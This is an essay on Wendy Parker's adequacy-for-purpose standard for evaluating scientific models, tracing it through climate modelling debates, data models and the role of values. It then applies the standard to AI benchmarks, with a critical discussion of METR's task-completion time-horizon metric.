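# Wendy Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view and its application to AI forecasts and evaluations

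## What it means for a model to be adequate for a purpose

Adequacy for purpose is a standard for judging scientific models by whether particular people, working in a particular way and in particular circumstances, can do a particular job with them. A model here is a representation that people use to learn about something else, such as a computer simulation of the atmosphere, a set of equations for groundwater flow, or a laboratory mouse that stands in for a human patient. A more familiar standard is how accurately and completely a model represents its target (the thing it is a model of), with a perfect copy as the ideal.

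Scientists have written about judging models by their purpose since at least the 1970s, and in 2007 the US National Research Council described model evaluation as deciding whether and when a model suits its intended purpose. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, noticed that advocates of this idea had said very little about what adequacy is. She offered definitions in *Model Evaluation* (2020), after a decade of work on a narrower question about climate models.

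### The trouble with confirming a model

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and computes how air, heat and moisture move between them. When the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd described these models, in her half of Lloyd and Parker's *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009), the boxes were 100 to 300 kilometres wide. Many clouds are far smaller than that, so modellers use a parameterization, a formula that estimates the effect of the clouds from the average conditions in the box. They also tune the model, adjusting its uncertain numbers so that the output fits observations better. Parker's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Climate Science*, describes both practices. Nobody who builds such a model believes all of it is true. If it then reproduces the warming of the twentieth century, something has gone right, but it is not obvious what the match is evidence for.

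Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, warned against reading too much into such matches. Their examples came from hydrology and geochemistry, where simulations had begun to inform decisions such as whether to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and where modellers often called their simulations "verified" or "validated". To verify a model is to show that it is true, and they argued that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning that the modeller never has all the data and fills the gaps with assumptions that may fail in the next case. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction was correct is also a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. For example, suppose a person says she will stay home and work on a paper if it rains. If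 you find her at home working, you cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed home in good weather to work on an important paper.

Their practical points are harder to dismiss. Very different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel, so a faulty model can look correct, often without anyone being able to tell. A model that fits the past may also fail to predict the future, because an input error too small to disturb the historical fit can grow over a longer run, or because the system itself can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared a model's forecast with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

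They wrote that agreement with observation can still "confirm" a model, as long as everyone understands that confirmation comes in degrees and is always partial.

Parker thinks that this concession brings back the overconfidence. On some philosophical accounts, a model is an object or a structure, which cannot be true or false. If one instead treats the model as a very complicated hypothesis, its own makers know that it is false, so there is little sense in trying to confirm it. People who think of a model as confirmed also tend to trust all its results, including those that its idealizations distort. This is a real danger in climate science. Lloyd herself reports a comparison by Gleckler and colleagues, who found that a model's accuracy on one climate variable usually does not imply equal accuracy on another.

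Lloyd nevertheless argued that climate models deserve more credit than they get. She used a result in probability theory by Branden Fitelson to argue that if a model fits ocean temperatures and, independently, air pressures, the two successes together support it more strongly than either does alone. One of her best cases is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Models matched the observed change in its height, and modellers could not have tuned them to do so because they do not use that information in building them. Parker (2009) replied in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* that such matches might confirm hypotheses about a model's adequacy for particular purposes, but not the model itself.

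Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to. Lloyd takes for granted that people judge a model relative to their purposes. Parker, in her part of Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker's *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (2020), grants that a broad run of successes gives some reason to think that a model's equations roughly capture the processes at work, at least on some scales. But Parker seems to be right on the point at issue. A hypothesis already known to be false has probability zero, and ordinary evidence can't raise it. Fitelson's result can therefore help only a hypothesis that might be true, such as the claim that a model is roughly right about how the oceans carry heat, or that it is adequate for some stated job. It can't help the claim that the model is true.

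### Two kinds of adequacy, and fitness

A model is adequate for a purpose if someone can use it to achieve that purpose, but Parker points out that this can be read in several ways. On a very weak reading, somebody need only be able to succeed with the model sometimes, in some possible way. Parker sets this reading aside and defines two stronger kinds of adequacy. In what follows, M is the model and P is the purpose, which for Parker is simply a goal, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something.

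- M is adequate for P in an instance if and only if using M on that occasion achieves P.
- M is adequate for P in a context of use if and only if, in uses of that type, the user is very likely to achieve P.

The instance definition requires only that the model succeed on a particular occasion. If a forecaster uses a model to predict a particular heat wave correctly, the model was adequate for that purpose in that instance, even if it misses most other heat waves. People usually want to know more generally whether they can rely on the model when they use it in their normal way. That question is about a context of use, so anyone asking it must specify the type of user, the method and the range of circumstances.

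Parker allows the likelihood that counts as "very likely" to vary from case to case, depending for example on how important it is to achieve P. An evaluator therefore has to set at least a rough threshold before judging whether a model is adequate. Presumably the threshold should be higher for a model used to decide whether to evacuate a town than for one used to help surfers choose a beach. Parker takes no position on whether the likelihood is a long-run frequency or something else.

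Parker's main example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at certain coastal locations will exceed a hazardous level, fixed beforehand, during a 48-hour forecast period. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure for generating predictions. The circumstances are the usual ones: the computers have power, and the climate is like today's. If the model is adequate in this context, then whenever the forecasters use it in this way they are very likely to be right about whether the surge will pass the threshold. (Real surge forecasts may come as probabilities. Parker uses a yes-or-no version because the scoring of probabilistic forecasts is a contested subject of its own.)

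The yes-or-no version makes it easy to see that a more accurate model is not always more adequate. Suppose that the hazardous level at one town is three metres, and that surges there are always either below one metre or above five. A model that is wrong by a full metre every time will still get every warning right. If surges at the next town cluster around three metres, with the same hazardous level, a model with errors of only twenty centimetres will often give the wrong warning, and so may well be inadequate there.

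The definition for contexts of use concerns what would happen if people used the model in the stated way, so a model can meet it even if nobody ever uses it that way. A model is also unlikely to meet it by luck. One correct forecast can be a fluke, but a model that would bring success almost every time across a wide range of cases probably has properties that explain this. The surge model, for example, might represent well enough the physical processes that control surge at those locations.

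A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many purposes can be achieved to different degrees. For these, Parker uses adequacy to define a model's fitness. She breaks the purpose into a ranked set of achievements, {Pmin, …, Pmax}, from the least that would be acceptable to the most that anyone wants. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is. Her example is a model for teaching world geography to high school students in Illinois. Any gain in knowledge counts as a success, but a larger gain is better. If one model would almost always produce at least a certain gain, and another would almost always produce only a smaller one, the first is fitter. This holds even when different teachers use the two models in different ways, as long as the ranking of achievements is the same.

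### The problem space

On Parker's view, a model's adequacy depends on who uses it and how, so a good relation between the model and its target is not enough. The model must jointly suit the target (T), the user (U), the methodology (W), the background circumstances (B) and the purpose (P). She calls these the dimensions of a problem space, and an adequate model is a solution within it.

Parker gives an example of failure for each of the three dimensions that people tend to forget, which are circumstances, users and methodology. A physical model used for teaching may be so sensitive that vibration in the room disrupts it. A mathematical model may have very accurate equations that are too complex for its users to pick out the explanation they are looking for. A computer model used for prediction may contain an idealization that amplifies the common errors in the data from which each run starts.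 The same model might predict the same target well enough if it were used with a better method of estimating the starting conditions.

The last two failures also show that modelers cannot decide how a model should represent its target without considering who will use it and in what procedure. The equations should carry only as much detail as suits the people who have to understand them, and whether an idealization is harmless depends on the errors that the surrounding procedure introduces into the model.

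Parker discusses a model that Haasnoot and colleagues assessed in 2014 for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands to the end of the century. Its results on floods and droughts had to be accurate enough, but it also had to run fast because the team wanted to explore many courses of action within a five-year programme. Haasnoot and colleagues also praised the model for being transparent and easy to adapt, because they planned to work through the options with the people affected. A more detailed model that took weeks per run might have represented the delta better but been useless to them.

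A problem space usually has more than one solution. A predictive model can succeed because all its errors are small, or because its errors are large and mostly cancel. To find out whether a new drug will relieve certain symptoms better than an existing one, one scientist might use laboratory animals and another might use a simulation of molecular chemistry, and both could get the right answer. So there is no general list of features that make a model adequate, though Parker leaves open whether someone could work out a useful theory for particular types of purpose.

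The same model can be judged adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. The conference talk *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discussed a group of recent climate models whose estimates of the Earth's sensitivity to greenhouse gases fell outside a range that had been stable for decades. The models had excellent pedigrees and performed well on many measures. Climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

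### Where accuracy comes in

Truth still matters when a model is judged by its fitness for a purpose. A scientist's purpose can be to represent some part of the world accurately, in which case adequacy requires an accurate representation. A purpose can also require getting the right answer for roughly the right reasons, and a model that is right only because its errors happen to cancel would fail that requirement. The evaluator also wants to know whether it is true that the model is adequate.

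Parker denies that a closer likeness is always better. Modellers sometimes misrepresent a target on purpose, leaving out a process they know is operating to see how much difference it makes. Parker restates her view for datasets in *Climate Science* (2024), where she agrees that fidelity is usually desirable and denies only that more of it is always preferable or that nothing else ever matters. For example, most people will learn more about global warming from a graph than from a spreadsheet holding the same numbers.

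Parker says a model's practical features matter as much as its relation to the target, but only in a limited sense. Scientists can fail to reach their goal with a model that has the wrong practical features just as surely as with one that gets the target wrong. One might object that this still undervalues accuracy, because as computing power grows and practical limits fall away, only the relation between model and target will count, and high-fidelity models will serve almost every purpose. Parker replies that high-fidelity models are indeed desirable for many purposes, now and in the long run, but that some reasons for preferring simpler ones, such as the limits of human understanding, may never go away. In any case, scientists have to work with the models and computers they have.

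This seems a good answer, although accuracy matters more in some cases than the word "equally" might suggest. When people use a model to predict outside the conditions in which it has been tested, they may learn little from its past success, and their best reason to trust it may be that it gets the underlying processes right. The climate scientist Reto Knutti has made this point about projections of future climate. Parker can accept it without changing her view, since the purpose, prediction under new conditions, makes accuracy about processes matter so much.

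Some of the Yucca Mountain modellers had said that a model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", which for them meant showing compliance with federal regulations. In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues objected that this begs the question of whether the regulations are adequate. Parker's definitions do not settle that kind of question, nor does she intend them to. An evaluator can use them to judge a model once somebody has chosen the purpose, but if the purpose is badly chosen, a poor model can seem adequate.

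### From climate models to data and AI

Two extensions make it reasonable to apply the view to artificial intelligence (AI). Parker states that her definitions apply to tools other than scientific models, and that the tool may be a set of models or a whole forecasting system that contains a model. In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) apply the same standard to data, which they understand as records of the results of an inquiry that involves interacting with the world.

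Bokulich and Parker's running example is a rain gauge, which collects too little rain when the wind blows. A meteorologist who adds up the weekly readings might get an annual total within 8% of the truth. The readings were adequate in that instance if she needed to be within 10%, but not if she needed to be within 5%. With wind measurements and a good enough formula for how much rain the gauge misses, she could correct the same readings and perhaps get within 5%. Bokulich and Parker therefore add another kind of adequacy, which depends on whether the user has the resources to achieve the purpose in some coherent way. They also loosen the definition for single instances slightly, so a use that would very likely succeed also counts. An error in the data matters only if it interferes with the purpose. If a reading of 35 millimetres is too low, the user can still conclude that more than 10 millimetres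 fell.

A score on an AI benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, counts as data in Parker's sense because it records how an AI system did on those tasks. A curve that a forecaster fits to several years of such scores is a model in her sense. One can therefore ask whether either is adequate for a given user and purpose. Parker's 2020 paper does not discuss AI forecasting, so applying her definitions to benchmarks and trend lines is an inference, but a small one because the definitions are not specific to climate.

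Parker and AI researchers mean different things by "model evaluation". AI researchers normally use "model" for a trained AI, such as Claude or GPT, and "model evaluation" for testing what it can do or how it behaves. For Parker, model evaluation means finding out whether a representation is good enough for a job. When a laboratory runs a benchmark, the AI system is the target, the thing people want to learn about, and the benchmark is the tool. The "model evaluation" that an AI researcher reports is the result of using that tool. Parker's kind of evaluation would examine whether the tool was adequate for the conclusion drawn from it, which a high score does not show.

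## How to test a claim of adequacy, and objections to the method

A claim that a model is adequate for a purpose is a hypothesis about what will happen when people use it, so an evaluator can look for evidence for and against the claim. Parker's advice in *Model Evaluation* amounts to four steps: stating the purpose and what would count as achieving it, describing the use, gathering evidence, and weighing it. She adds that the procedure need not always be strict, though it deserves more care when a mistaken verdict could do serious harm.

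### Stating the claim

Purposes are often vague. Scientists who want a model to explain how a drug inhibits activity in some part of the brain must first decide what they would accept as an explanation, and they may disagree. Practical purposes usually need to be split up too. If a government wants to protect a region from floods, it needs the model to predict what various policies would do, so the model should be tested for that purpose.

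The second step is to describe the use. Parker distinguishes adequacy in practice, which concerns how people actually use a model, from adequacy in principle, which concerns competent and conscientious users who follow an ideal method in favourable conditions. An evaluator who tests a model only with experts therefore learns little about how well ordinary staff will use it.

### Four kinds of evidence

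Some evidence comes from how a model is constructed. A climate model with a "slab" ocean does not simulate currents, so it cannot give insight into how ocean dynamics will change as greenhouse gases rise. An evaluator can reject it for that purpose without running it. Construction can also count in a model's favour. If a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory, an evaluator has some reason to expect that tests on it will show whether a drug works against a human disease.

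Favourable evidence of this kind tends to be weaker, because a model can contain a part that looks right but does not work as needed. In *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard discuss a study of the North American Great Lakes in which Briley and colleagues found that only a third of the climate models in one generation represented the processes needed to simulate the lakes' temperature and ice cover, which largely determine rain and snow in the region. Many of the other models included something resembling the lakes. That may be good enough for estimating how the whole planet responds to greenhouse gases, but not for planning water supplies in Michigan.

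Evaluators can also check how well a model's components perform. Engineers sometimes do this rigorously, against requirements they set beforehand based on the whole model's purpose. They might require, for example, that one component's results for some variable stay within 5% of the observed values.

A direct test samples the kind of use that the claim is about. To find out whether a model is adequate for predicting the output of a set of wind turbines to a certain accuracy, an evaluator can take a sample of predictions that users made with it in the normal way and check whether almost all were accurate enough. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the sample, and on whether it is random or contains unusually easy or hard cases. Suppose that "very likely" means at least 95% of the time. A model that succeeds only 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in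 all of twenty trials. To rule out a success rate below 95% with the same confidence, the evaluator needs 59 successes without a failure. These figures assume that the trials are independent, which consecutive days of similar weather are not. A claim about a single occasion is much easier to test, because the evaluator only has to wait a day and compare the forecast with the power that the turbines produced.

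Direct tests are often impractical. Directly testing whether a model can simulate the spread of radioactive material from a nuclear reactor would require waiting for a breach. Climate modellers make projections for several scenarios of future emissions, at most one of which will happen. In such cases evaluators test the model indirectly, using its performance in a different use to argue about its adequacy for the intended one. For the reactor, they might check how well the model simulates the spread of other materials in places where measurements exist. If the land is flat in those places but rugged around the reactor, success there only weakly supports the claim that the model is adequate for the reactor.

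The reason is that a result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the notation of probability theory, with A for "the model is adequate" and R for "it passed the test":

P(A | R) / P(not A | R) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(R | A) / P(R | not A)]

Parker gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an evaluator starts out 50% confident that the model is adequate. On flat land, an adequate model would pass the test 95% of the time, but an inadequate one would pass 80% of the time, because flat land is easy. A pass would then raise the evaluator's confidence only to about 54%. If the test sites were as rugged as the reactor's surroundings, and an adequate model would still pass 95% of the time but an inadequate one only 20%, a pass would raise it to about 83%. So the tested use has to resemble the intended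 use in whatever might make the model fail, and other similarities hardly matter.

A poor result can mislead in the same way. A weather model may do badly in a test but well in normal use if testers give it less information about starting conditions than forecasters normally have. Parker concedes that it can be quite hard to know what to expect from an adequate model in an unfamiliar test.

### Errors that cancel

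An evaluator can, at least in principle, assess a model's accuracy one aspect at a time and add up the findings. Parker points out that this often doesn't work for adequacy, because an error in one part may do no harm if another part offsets it. Winsberg and Harvard note in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024) that climate modellers have deliberately used wrong formulas for cloud formation to compensate for other known errors. Winsberg and colleagues describe an older example, in which John von Neumann's team at the Manhattan Project tried to simulate shock waves on a grid that was too coarse and got spurious oscillations around the shock. The team damped these with an "artificial viscosity" far too high to correspond to anything real, and many fluid simulations still depend on this technique. The correction can also lie outside the model, as when weather forecasters adjust its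 output for known biases.

Cancelling errors can also make a poor model look good, as Oreskes and colleagues warned. In a study of the Upper Colorado River Basin by Lehner and colleagues, which Winsberg and colleagues also discuss, one climate model's estimate of the change in runoff agreed well with those of other models. It agreed only because gross errors in how its runoff responded to precipitation and to temperature cancelled out. A water manager could not count on the errors to keep cancelling if temperature and precipitation changed in different proportions.

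An evaluator therefore cannot say how well a component should fit observations without some idea of how the model is supposed to succeed. If the model works by keeping every error small, a 30% error in one variable counts against its adequacy. If it works because large errors reliably offset each other, a 30% error is unsurprising, provided that an opposite error appears elsewhere. Parker sees an advantage in this, since comparing the model with observations may also reveal how it manages to be adequate. Evaluators need to know that anyway to judge whether the errors will keep cancelling in the intended use.

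### A water model for the Rhine delta

Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (2014), in *Fit for purpose?*, evaluated their fast, simplified physical model of the Rhine delta much as Parker describes. They used the model to screen and rank sequences of water policies, which they called adaptation pathways. They compared whole sequences because some decisions taken now limit what anyone can do later. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, explain that the team worked out the conditions of adequacy with the people affected. The team accepted errors too small to matter to a decision, and then turned the accuracy they needed into closed questions.

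The team gathered several kinds of evidence. They checked that the model contained the relevant variables and compared its results with those of more complex models. They tested the component that distributes water by simulating past years and checking whether it correctly put the levels of key lakes above or below the thresholds where serious damage begins. This test was well chosen because an error that leaves a lake on the right side of its threshold would rarely change a decision. The team could not test the model's long-range predictions directly, so they used indirect checks, such as changing features of the dikes in the model and asking whether flood damage fell by an amount that experts and stakeholders found plausible. This evidence is weaker because such a check would not reveal a mistake that the experts share.

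Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking, and that a complex model could supply more detail afterwards. But Parker notes that, although the model passed each check, they did not explain why passing this particular set of checks was enough. She finds much the same gap in general guidance by Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, who list considerations for judging a predictive model but say little about how to combine them.

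To complete the argument, the team would have needed to argue that a model which passed all the checks would very likely rank the pathways correctly. They could have started by noting that a model can rank pathways correctly even if its predictions are inaccurate. If it overstates flood damage by 20% under every policy, for example, the order stays the same. But an error that makes dikes, but not water storage, look better than they are could reverse the order, and an expert asked whether the results look plausible would notice it only if it were large.

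Parker suggests that a theory of how to combine evidence might come from Bayesian reasoning, as in the reactor example, or from error statistics, in which evaluators ask whether a claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Neither approach removes the practical difficulties Parker lists in her 2024 handbook chapter, also called *Model Evaluation*: scarce observations, models too opaque to understand, the need to judge parts together, and uncertainty about how to measure quality. She accepts that evaluators sometimes cannot reach a confident conclusion.

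### One set of models, two verdicts

The climate models that were unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases belonged to CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which research centres run their models on common experiments. Researchers commonly give every model's results equal weight, a practice called "model democracy". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, departed from this practice when estimating future warming. The philosopher Joel Katzav gives two reasons for the departure in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*. The sensitive models did relatively poorly at simulating recent global temperatures, and methods that rely more on observations suggested that such high sensitivities were very unlikely.

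Neither reason automatically applies to other variables. A model that simulates recent global temperatures better may not be better at predicting changes in regional rainfall, so it may be a mistake to discard a "hot" model for predicting rainfall. The talk *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* presented the scientists' practice of treating variables differently as an example of judging models by their purpose.

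Katzav doubts that the IPCC should have given the hot models less weight, even when projecting warming. Scientists already worry that the available models cover too few extreme outcomes, and this step removes some of the extremes they do produce. His objection is persuasive if the purpose is to find out how bad warming could get, but less so if it is to produce a best estimate.

### Asking only for possibilities

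Katzav objects more generally to Parker's method. In 2014 he argued that evaluators usually cannot establish that a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change to within a stated margin of error, and that they should ask only whether its results are real possibilities, roughly things we have no good reason to think could not happen. Parker replies that asking this still means judging the model's adequacy, for the easier purpose of revealing possibilities. More generally, she recommends that when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they look for a related, less demanding purpose that people also care about.

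Katzav has since restated the problem in a way that makes it look harder. Suppose scientists find an error in a climate model and want to know how much it affects a prediction. Their main tool for answering quantitative questions about the climate is the same kind of model, so they can't work out the error's effect. His example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse only if modellers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw affected predictions for the present century.

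Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that if models revealed only possibilities, scientists would lose results that they have good reason to accept. To find out how much of the observed warming is due to greenhouse gases, they fit an equation which, much simplified, is

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + υ

Here Y is the observed change in temperature, each X is the pattern that one factor (such as greenhouse gases) would produce, each β is the share of the change due to that factor, and υ is the climate's internal variability. If β for greenhouse gases is 0.95, they caused 95% of the warming. But the patterns usually come from climate models. If those patterns are only possibilities, we can conclude only that greenhouse gases possibly caused the warming. Dethier adds that some models from as early as the 1970s predicted the relationship between greenhouse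 gases and temperature quite well.

Katzav does not dispute such successes. He asks what they imply for a given prediction, and says that success with global temperature is irrelevant to doubts about the Atlantic circulation. Both seem right about their own examples, which suggests that evaluators should judge adequacy one purpose at a time, as Parker proposes. Katzav would resist this because models represent internal variability poorly, and that variability affects nearly every prediction of interest.

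Parker's reply saves her view, but the easier purpose may not meet the user's need. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs more than a list of levels that the sea might reach. Parker accepts that evaluators may sometimes be unsure whether a model is adequate for anything people currently want from it. She seems right to attribute this to the limits of our knowledge rather than to a fault in the method. But an evaluator would be at fault for approving a model for revealing possibilities and then letting people use it for prediction.

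### Blame, and people who never meet

Another objection is that Parker's approach leads evaluators to blame models for other people's failings. It seems odd to call a highly accurate model inadequate because its users cannot understand it or spoil its results with a poor method. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only in those uses and may be adequate in many others. Scientists also often want to know whether they will succeed with the method they have, even if it is flawed. And a verdict of inadequacy leaves open what to change, since the best remedy may be to train the users or improve the method.

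That remedy is harder to apply when the people who make a tool have no contact with those who use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that a separation between the producers and users of data can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good evaluative tool. Wallis challenges Bokulich and Parker's account of data with an example from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational analysis of data about communities of microbes.

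With such a separation, producers may not know what later users will want, so they have no definite purpose to test for, and users may not know which choices the producers made in processing the data. Users' intentions can't make up for this gap in knowledge. Suárez and Boem (2022), in *Technology-Driven Surrogates and the Perils of Epistemic Misalignment*, also draw on microbiome research, and they challenge the idea that a user's decision makes something an appropriate stand-in for what is being studied. For example, a common method identifies the bacteria in a sample by sequencing a single gene. A researcher who wants to know what those bacteria are doing can't make the resulting data suitable by choosing to use it.

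If this is the trouble, adequacy could still be the right standard, since the data either will or will not serve the later user, even if nobody is well placed to find out. But Wallis's claim is about adequacy as a tool for evaluation, and a standard that nobody can apply is a poor tool. Parker's view allows a partial answer, because evaluators can first find out how accurate a representation is and later judge its adequacy for particular purposes. Producers could do the first job and users the second. Relatedly, Winsberg and colleagues hold that model builders have a duty to be as explicit as possible about what a model is and is not adequate for. Dividing the work between producers and users succeeds only if producers pass on enough information. Even then, Wallis would be partly right, since producers would spend most of their time judging something other than adequacy for a purpose.

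### Values in the choice of purpose

Evidence alone does not determine the purpose, so somebody still has to choose it. Many philosophers have defended the "value-free ideal" that scientists should assess a claim using only considerations that bear on its truth. Lusk and Elliott argue that people who reject this ideal need an account of how to assess claims for aims other than truth, and that Parker's view can provide one.

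They discuss a case from California, which tested a faster way of assessing whether chemicals are toxic. The fast method was slightly more likely than the standard one to classify a safe chemical as toxic or a toxic one as safe. But the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 toxic chemicals are on sale. If the standard method detects 95% of the toxic chemicals it is used on, but can be used on only ten a year, it will identify nine or ten in the first year. If the fast method detects 90% and can be used on all 100 in that year, it will identify 90.

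Lusk and Elliott think effective regulation requires a method that is at once accurate enough, fast enough, predictable enough for manufacturers and clear enough for officials. A very accurate method that treated every chemical as a special case would fail, because it would be slow and nobody could predict its results. They therefore think it is wrong to say, as some philosophers would, that speed, a practical value, "trumps" accuracy here. If two methods meet all the requirements, regulators can still compare their fitness by asking which combination of speed and accuracy serves the purpose better.

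Values therefore enter when people decide what regulation is for and how much safety to demand. Once they have decided, whether a method is adequate is a factual question. Lusk and Elliott hope that this might partly reconcile the two sides, since scientists could assess claims of adequacy purely for their truth, even though the claims refer to people's goals. They expect critics to reply that values will also affect how scientists assess these claims, and suggest that the claim itself might take such considerations into account, for instance by specifying how likely success must be.

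That answer is incomplete, because how often a method must succeed differs from how sure the evaluator must be that it does. Two regulators might agree that a method has to be right about nine chemicals in ten, but disagree about whether a trial on fifty chemicals is enough evidence to adopt it. If one worries more about leaving poisons on the market and the other about banning harmless products, wording the claim more precisely will not settle their disagreement.

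## Judging tests of what AI systems can do

AI researchers raise the same kind of question about benchmarks that Parker raises about climate models, but they usually ask about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. An exception is a July 2026 essay on sequential decision-making, which applied her view to machine learning. Construct validity overlaps with adequacy for purpose, but a test can have construct validity and still be inadequate for a particular user. An algebra test might measure skill at algebra very well and still be useless to an accountant choosing an AI system, if her work involves hardly any algebra.

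The same score can also serve one purpose and fail another. People can use it to compare AI systems and see whether new ones are improving, or to show that a system has reached a certain level of ability. A constant error can undermine the second use without affecting the first. Similarly, a boxer whose bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high can still see whether he is losing weight, but if he doesn't know about the error, he may be wrong about whether he has made the limit for his fight.

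### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes one of the most widely cited measurements of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts the system will complete at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can check. METR pays professionals in these fields to attempt the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.

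The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each system:

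success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and b are numbers that METR chooses to fit the results. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The larger b is, the faster success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

If an AI system had h = 5 hours and b = 1, its horizon at 80% reliability would be 1 hour 15 minutes, because 1/p − 1 is 0.25. At 98% reliability, 1/p − 1 is about 0.02, so the horizon would be about 6 minutes.

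The hours in a five-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, as a gauge of its difficulty, and not how long the AI system can work alone. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who finds out which of these groups her own work resembles can predict whether the system will succeed on it much better than she could from the horizon alone.

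### Why the curve is a poor guide to delegation

Suppose a manager wants to hand over jobs that need 98% reliability to an AI system. One of the method's main authors writes in a note for METR that some jobs do need at least that much to be worth automating, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Jobs of up to six minutes seem safe according to the formula, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The table keeps the invented 50% horizon at five hours and changes only the slope.

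| Slope b | 80% horizon | 98% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1.25 | 1 hour 39 minutes | 13 minutes |

The 80% horizon roughly doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the 98% horizon grows almost sixfold. Reliability that high has to be observed directly to be measured, and METR's note estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the whole suite contains. The calculation that gave 59 straight successes in the wind-turbine example gives a similar figure, 299, when the standard is 99%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no AI system could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every system's 99% horizon as zero.

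Real AI systems do not follow the curve well at the easy end either. On METR's curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve. A later research note from METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

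Even the 50% horizon is an imprecise measure of how capable a system is. In 2025 METR estimated it for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is too wide to certify that the system succeeds at half of all four-hour software tasks. The horizon is much better at showing the direction of progress. GPT-4's estimated horizon is 4 minutes, and the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about 27 times that. But METR's note says it makes little sense to care whether a new AI system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

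A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine learning research tasks. The note's author suspects that the drop is due to the small number of tasks. It could also mean that the system had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

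Re-estimates made with different methods offer some reassurance. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 AI systems on its January suite, and most of the new horizons fell within the earlier intervals, although the intervals are wide enough that this is not a demanding test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human timings, as large as the usual difference between two people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the slope of the trend stays the same, much as the boxer's faulty scale still shows his progress.

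### Other work, longer work and judgment

A certificate would also have to specify the kind of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, where an AI system has to operate a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon on software corresponds to 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual computer use. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years might need far less time, so an employer cannot simply compare the horizon with the time her own staff take.

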